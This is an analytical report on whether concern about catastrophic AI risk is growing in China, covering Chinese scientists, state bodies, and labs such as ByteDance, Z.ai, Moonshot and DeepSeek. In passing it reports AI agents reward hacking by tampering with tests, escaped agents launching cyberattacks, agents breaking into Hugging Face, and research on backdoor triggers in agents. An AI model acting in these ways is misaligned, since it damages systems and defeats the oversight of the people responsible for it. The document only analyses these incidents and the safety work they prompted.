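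## Is concern about catastrophic risk growing inside Chinese labs?

Concern about catastrophic risk has clearly grown among Chinese scientists and probably among officials. The evidence about companies is more limited, and most of it dates from the second half of 2026. Analysts who write that "China" now worries about AI often group together Tsinghua professors, state think tanks and start-ups. Evidence about one of these groups is weak evidence about the others, because a professor's warning about extinction need not delay any product, and a ministry worried about loss of control may not require companies to test for it.

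### How the concern spread

In August 2024, Sheehan found that concern about catastrophic AI risk had started among elite scientists and then gained some acceptance in policy circles. One of his early examples is Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory and at that time the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He and his co-authors warned that a system able to improve itself might far surpass human abilities, and that the result would be catastrophic by default.

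Such warnings became more common after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper calling on major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Some of the same language appeared in official documents. An expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology called in 2021 for AI to stay under human control at all times, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the call in 2023. Sheehan points out that academics fill the government's advisory bodies and have more influence on policy than their American peers. Chinese executives are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate.

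Sheehan showed that concern about catastrophic risk was spreading, but he had much less evidence about companies and couldn't show that the concern had reached the people who build and release the models. His only examples were Zhipu and a former president of Baidu. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, joined Chinese and Western scientists in signing a March 2024 statement on red lines that AI developers should not cross, and the company signed the Seoul commitments two months later. The former Baidu president spoke publicly about AI safety only after leaving the company. Sheehan also noticed that China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety research, unlike their American counterparts.

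Even the scientists disagreed at the World AI Conference in July 2024. Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, argued that AI research should urgently shift towards safety.

In late 2025 the scholars were still expressing much more concern about catastrophic risk than the officials were. Zeng Yi co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. The report warned of risks to human survival and proposed international protocols for halting dangerous deployments. AI Safety in China observed that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't address its safety. Around the same time, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the State Council should have the power to suspend work on extremely risky AI. He acknowledged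 that China's legal scholars hadn't even agreed whether the country needs a general AI law.

### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI measures academic interest by counting research papers. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, used a database, begun in April 2023, of papers on frontier safety. According to ZDNet Korea, the 2025 edition reported that the average number of papers per month had more than doubled in a year. The table also includes The Cognitive Revolution's figure for mid-2026.

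| Period | Papers a month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from spring 2023 | 6 |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| Baseline year in the 2025 edition | 11 |
| The year after that | 26 |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 |

The reports give output as 15 papers a month and then as 11, but output almost certainly didn't fall. The 11 looks like an average over a whole year, which would include the slow months of 2023 as well as the busier ones that followed. Six months at 6 papers and six months at 15, for example, average 10.5. The choice of baseline makes a big difference to the growth rate, since a rise to 26 papers a month is an increase of 136% from 11 but 73% from 15.

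Growth is fast on either baseline, but neither percentage is adjusted for China's total AI research output. If the total number of papers on large models also doubled, safety's share of them hardly changed. Concordia counted only papers about frontier models, mainly large models and AI for science, so a team that had spent years on the robustness of small image classifiers would have its papers counted once it switched to chatbots, even if it was no more worried than before.

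The change in topics is better evidence of growing concern than the totals. According to ZDNet Korea, Chinese researchers had started working actively on how to align systems smarter than people, how to detect deception by AI, and how to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. All of these topics had been marginal before. Developers don't need to study deceptive superhuman AI to get a chatbot approved by the internet regulator, so the researchers who do study it presumably think the problem is real, or at least interesting.

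The monthly averages combine company and university papers, so they don't show how much of the research comes from companies. The closest evidence is Concordia's list of eleven key research groups in 2024, each of which needed a senior researcher among the last few authors of at least three frontier safety papers. Most of the groups were in universities, but the list also included ByteDance's team and Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. Tencent appears elsewhere in the report, through researchers at WeChat AI who worked with Peking University on planting hidden triggers in AI agents. Chinese companies do contribute, but the rise from 11 papers a month to 26 could have happened without any additional papers from the nine developers.

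### What officials have done and said

Chinese leaders' language about AI risk has become stronger. ZDNet Korea reports that at a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI judged the session's main themes familiar but saw the session as a strong signal that top leaders were paying more attention to both AI development and safety.

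In November 2025, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low risk, which suggests less concern. Its rankings combined the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and loss of control scored low on the last two. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher, at medium, because they are likely and the technology already exists, even though the harm is fairly small.

The method ranks loss of control lower twice for the same reason, since the technology's immaturity counts against it directly and is also the main reason the harm seems unlikely. The risk would move up the list only once the technology was mature, which is rather late to start preparing for a risk of this kind. CAICT partly guards against this by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

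The ranking is evidence of only one state body's view at one moment. Three days after CAICT published it, the State Council's information office released a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals increasingly prominent. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China* that this was probably the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight these risks, which CAICT had left out. Soon afterwards, in February 2026, CAICT overhauled its safety benchmark and added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT may still have thought loss of control unlikely when it added the tests. Concordia AI notes that the industry alliance behind the AIIA commitments also led another set of safety commitments that month, for AI agents, which thirteen Chinese companies signed.

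Observers at the World AI Conference in July 2026 came away with different impressions of the officials, sometimes within one publication. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects separate accounts written for the Asia Society, an American non-profit. Paul Triolo called Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking, and a leading safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He thought Beijing was unlikely to accept proposals about loss of control over AI, but more likely to accept ones about stopping criminals and terrorists.

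Both may be right, since regulators may not yet have acted on the leader's July speech. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech wanted to see whether it would speed up technical safety research or only tighten regulators' control of the industry. By September, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from combining AI with biology. That favours Triolo's view, though flagging a risk falls well short of regulating it.

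### The reply to Amodei

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called on American AI companies to slow down together so that safeguards could keep pace with the technology. The Trump administration rejected the idea, partly on the grounds that China wasn't slowing down.

Beijing rejected it too. Kendra Schaefer reviewed the Chinese responses on the Trivium China podcast. China issued a diplomatic statement opposing a coordinated slowdown. Global Times questioned Amodei's motives, and China Daily called his letter a "self-serving bid for profit". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that hinted that American labs were hypocritical but also discussed some of the existential risks Amodei had raised.

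All of these replies came from the state or its newspapers. No head of a Chinese AI company seems to have answered Amodei in public. This may be because Chinese executives, as Sheehan points out, rarely lead public debates on policy. Once diplomats and the security minister had spoken, a chief executive also had little to gain by agreeing with Amodei and not much more by repeating the official line, so the executives' silence reveals little about their private opinions.

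Schaefer thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. She thinks the replies only looked dismissive, and that people who took them at face value missed how much AI regulation Beijing was already planning. She adds that open-weight models have become a geopolitical position for China. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now derive from Chinese ones, so a slowdown would threaten something Beijing values.

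Official statements alone can't confirm Schaefer's reading, because a government that didn't care about AI risk at all would also say that it cared and that the trouble lay elsewhere. A better test is whether Beijing accepts burdensome safety measures that don't require it to concede the race, such as mandatory tests before a release. CAICT's new benchmark and the planned regulation support her reading, and Chen's essay helps a little, because he could have attacked the Americans without mentioning existential risk. Her reading seems the best available account of the state's position, but it doesn't show what Moonshot's staff think.

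### What people at the companies say

Based on conversations in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin reported that leading Chinese labs generally treated safety as a compliance obligation, not as a research priority of their own. He said developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, although some safety institutes were paying attention to it.

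Triolo saw much faster change, but in the state-backed institutes. He described Shanghai AI Lab as treating safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. He also found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Tencent before release. His optimism hardly conflicts with Graylin's pessimism, because the two were mostly describing different organisations.

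Several of the people Graylin spoke to argued that American chip restrictions undermine safety, because a lab short of computing power is likely to test its models less thoroughly. This argument suits companies that want more chips, and testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. The shortage is real, though. Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, heard about it from almost every AI researcher they talked to in China. These contributors support the restrictions, so they had no reason to exaggerate the shortage to help the companies, although reporting that the restrictions work does help their own case.

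Graylin also found that Chinese labs define AGI modestly, as AI smart enough to do human work, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse of Concordia similarly sees the Chinese AI community as less interested than America's in AGI timelines or AI that improves itself, and more interested in useful applications. People who don't expect superintelligence soon have less reason to worry about losing control of it, though they could still worry a good deal about cyberattacks.

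Executives at Chinese labs rarely speak publicly about catastrophic risk. At the 2024 international AI safety summit in Seoul, Zhang Peng of Zhipu said that safety might not be the most urgent problem but was extremely important and needed preparation in advance, ZDNet Korea reports. He probably wasn't just trying to please the summit, since he said safety might not be the most urgent problem. His view is also close to CAICT's ranking of loss of control as severe but not imminent, and a person can sincerely hold it and still do very little this year. Because the statement didn't commit him to any action, what his company and the other labs did later is better evidence of their concern.

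### ByteDance's new department

The clearest organisational change came in October 2026, when Seed, the ByteDance unit that develops its AI models, announced in an internal email that it was setting up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. "Alignment" here means making a model behave as people intend and stay within safety limits. *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, from Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, describes a remit that would have looked unusual at a Chinese company a year earlier. The department is to make AI agents safer and guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from advanced models. It will write rules for model behaviour, train models to follow them, build safety tests, monitor risks and work with outside testers.

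Yan Lin runs the department and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The department absorbed the Responsible AI team and part of the team that works on chat models. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* quotes the recruitment post, in which Seed said it planned to hire ten researchers initially, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California.

Ten researchers are a small commitment for ByteDance. In February 2026, Seed had nearly 100 open positions in the United States alone, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US*. The department is also partly a reorganisation, because the Responsible AI team was already publishing safety research by 2024. It is unclear how many people moved.

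Computing power could be Seed's most significant commitment to the team. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed promised the team computing capacity comparable to what its frontier-model teams get. If Seed keeps that promise, it is giving up something that Chinese researchers complain about lacking. IT Masters Mag describes the promise more vaguely, as resources "in keeping with" frontier research. Outsiders will have trouble checking either version, at least until the team publishes work that obviously took a lot of computing power.

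Yan's direct reporting line to Wu, who runs model development, partly addresses CAICT's worry about small safety departments with little influence. But Wu is also responsible for releasing better models, so he is the one who would have to accept a delay. None of the coverage mentions the department having the power to stop a release.

Several things could have prompted the move. UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*, from Taiwan, describes a series of incidents as the background, including cyberattacks by escaped agents. IT Masters Mag adds growing scrutiny in the United States and China and the talks between the two countries. ByteDance's own explanation is commercial, as Seed's staff concluded that safety and alignment now decide whether a company can deploy a model on a large scale. That motive may last longer than fear would, because a company that needs its agents to be reliable before it can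 sell them will keep paying for the work. But it gives ByteDance a much stronger reason to stop agents from deleting customers' files than to find out whether a model could help with a pathogen. The remit also includes biological and nuclear risks, which the sales argument doesn't require, and this is the best sign in the announcement of concern about catastrophic risk.

The Chinese news site The Paper reported that Seed was the first frontier lab in China to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. According to UDN, other Chinese teams had mostly left this work to their companies' general compliance systems. The AIIA signatories had promised safety teams in December 2024. If The Paper is right, the developers among them still mostly handled safety as part of compliance nearly two years later, as Graylin had heard in Shanghai.

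### Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek

Z.ai began a staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, reserving the features most useful for attacks for vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing weights (quoted in eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

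Z.ai stood out by publicly giving safety as its reason for the gap before releasing the weights, since such a gap wasn't new. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Z.ai's stated reason makes it harder for the company to release its next strong model without a similar check, because people will ask why there wasn't one.

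The delay hurt Z.ai, though probably not much. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model completed 34.5% of tasks on Z.ai's own coding benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 29.5% and behind Claude Fable 5 at 39.5%. Developers who wanted a strong open model could use Kimi K3 instead. But anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 immediately had to go through Z.ai's own service, and a model gets a lot of free publicity when its maker calls it too risky to give away at first.

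In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported alarm among security researchers about GLM-5.2, which rivalled leading American models at about half the running cost. That alarm may have prompted Z.ai to present its next model, GLM-5.3, as a benefit to defenders. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and it could point out that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also admitted it couldn't control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were out.

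Given that admission, the staged release makes sense mainly as a protection against cyberattacks. Defenders can use a few weeks' head start to fix holes in their software before attackers get the same tool. A head start would help much less with a model that could help make a pathogen, because nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen that quickly. Z.ai's policy is therefore decent evidence that the company is concerned about hacking, but it is little guide to how the company would handle a biological risk.

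Moonshot seems to have been under more pressure when it restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks, a change Concordia AI reported in October. The British and American government institutes had tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July, and journalists had reported on Kimi's answers about biological weapons. The restrictions can't affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded, but they would do some good in the next model if Moonshot builds them into its training. A company would have taken this step whether it was worried about the risks or wanted the criticism to stop, and refusing some hacking requests probably loses Moonshot few customers.

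DeepSeek's work against reward hacking is the hardest case to interpret. In October, Concordia covered the company's methods for reducing it in agents. Reward hacking is a central worry for people who fear loss of control, since the agent is pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend. But it also makes a product worse, because a customer who asks for working code doesn't want an agent that tampers with the tests, so DeepSeek would have had to work on it even if nobody there had thought about catastrophic risk.

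DeepSeek's decision to pay Concordia for an assessment it couldn't edit is better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because the assessment didn't improve its product. However, Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and counts on the state for long-term support. If so, its openness may partly reflect the state's interest in having a respectable national champion, and DeepSeek is a poorer guide to what an ordinary private company would do.

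### What the company evidence supports

In the second half of 2026, ByteDance, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all took steps on safety that went beyond political content. Graylin's account of labs that treat safety as compliance dates from July, before nearly all of these steps, so it may already be too harsh for those four, though it could still be accurate for the rest. Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun have taken no comparable steps that are publicly known, and Alibaba's main contribution has been research on how its agents misbehave.

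It is harder to tell whether the people inside the labs became more worried. Nobody appears to have surveyed staff at Chinese labs, either in 2024 or since, so there is no baseline for measuring growth. Every change also has a plausible commercial or political explanation, so a fairly unconcerned company could have taken most of the same steps, though concern may have played a part too.

Scientists such as Gao and Yao had argued about self-improving AI and extinction for years without much visible effect on what companies released. The companies acted after their own agents had crashed systems and cheated on tasks, American agents had broken into Hugging Face, and security researchers had complained about GLM-5.2. This order suggests that concern at the labs comes much more from practical trouble with agents and hacking than from the scientists' arguments. If so, it will probably keep growing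 as agents become more capable. It will be weakest for biological weapons, where labs get no small accidents to learn from.
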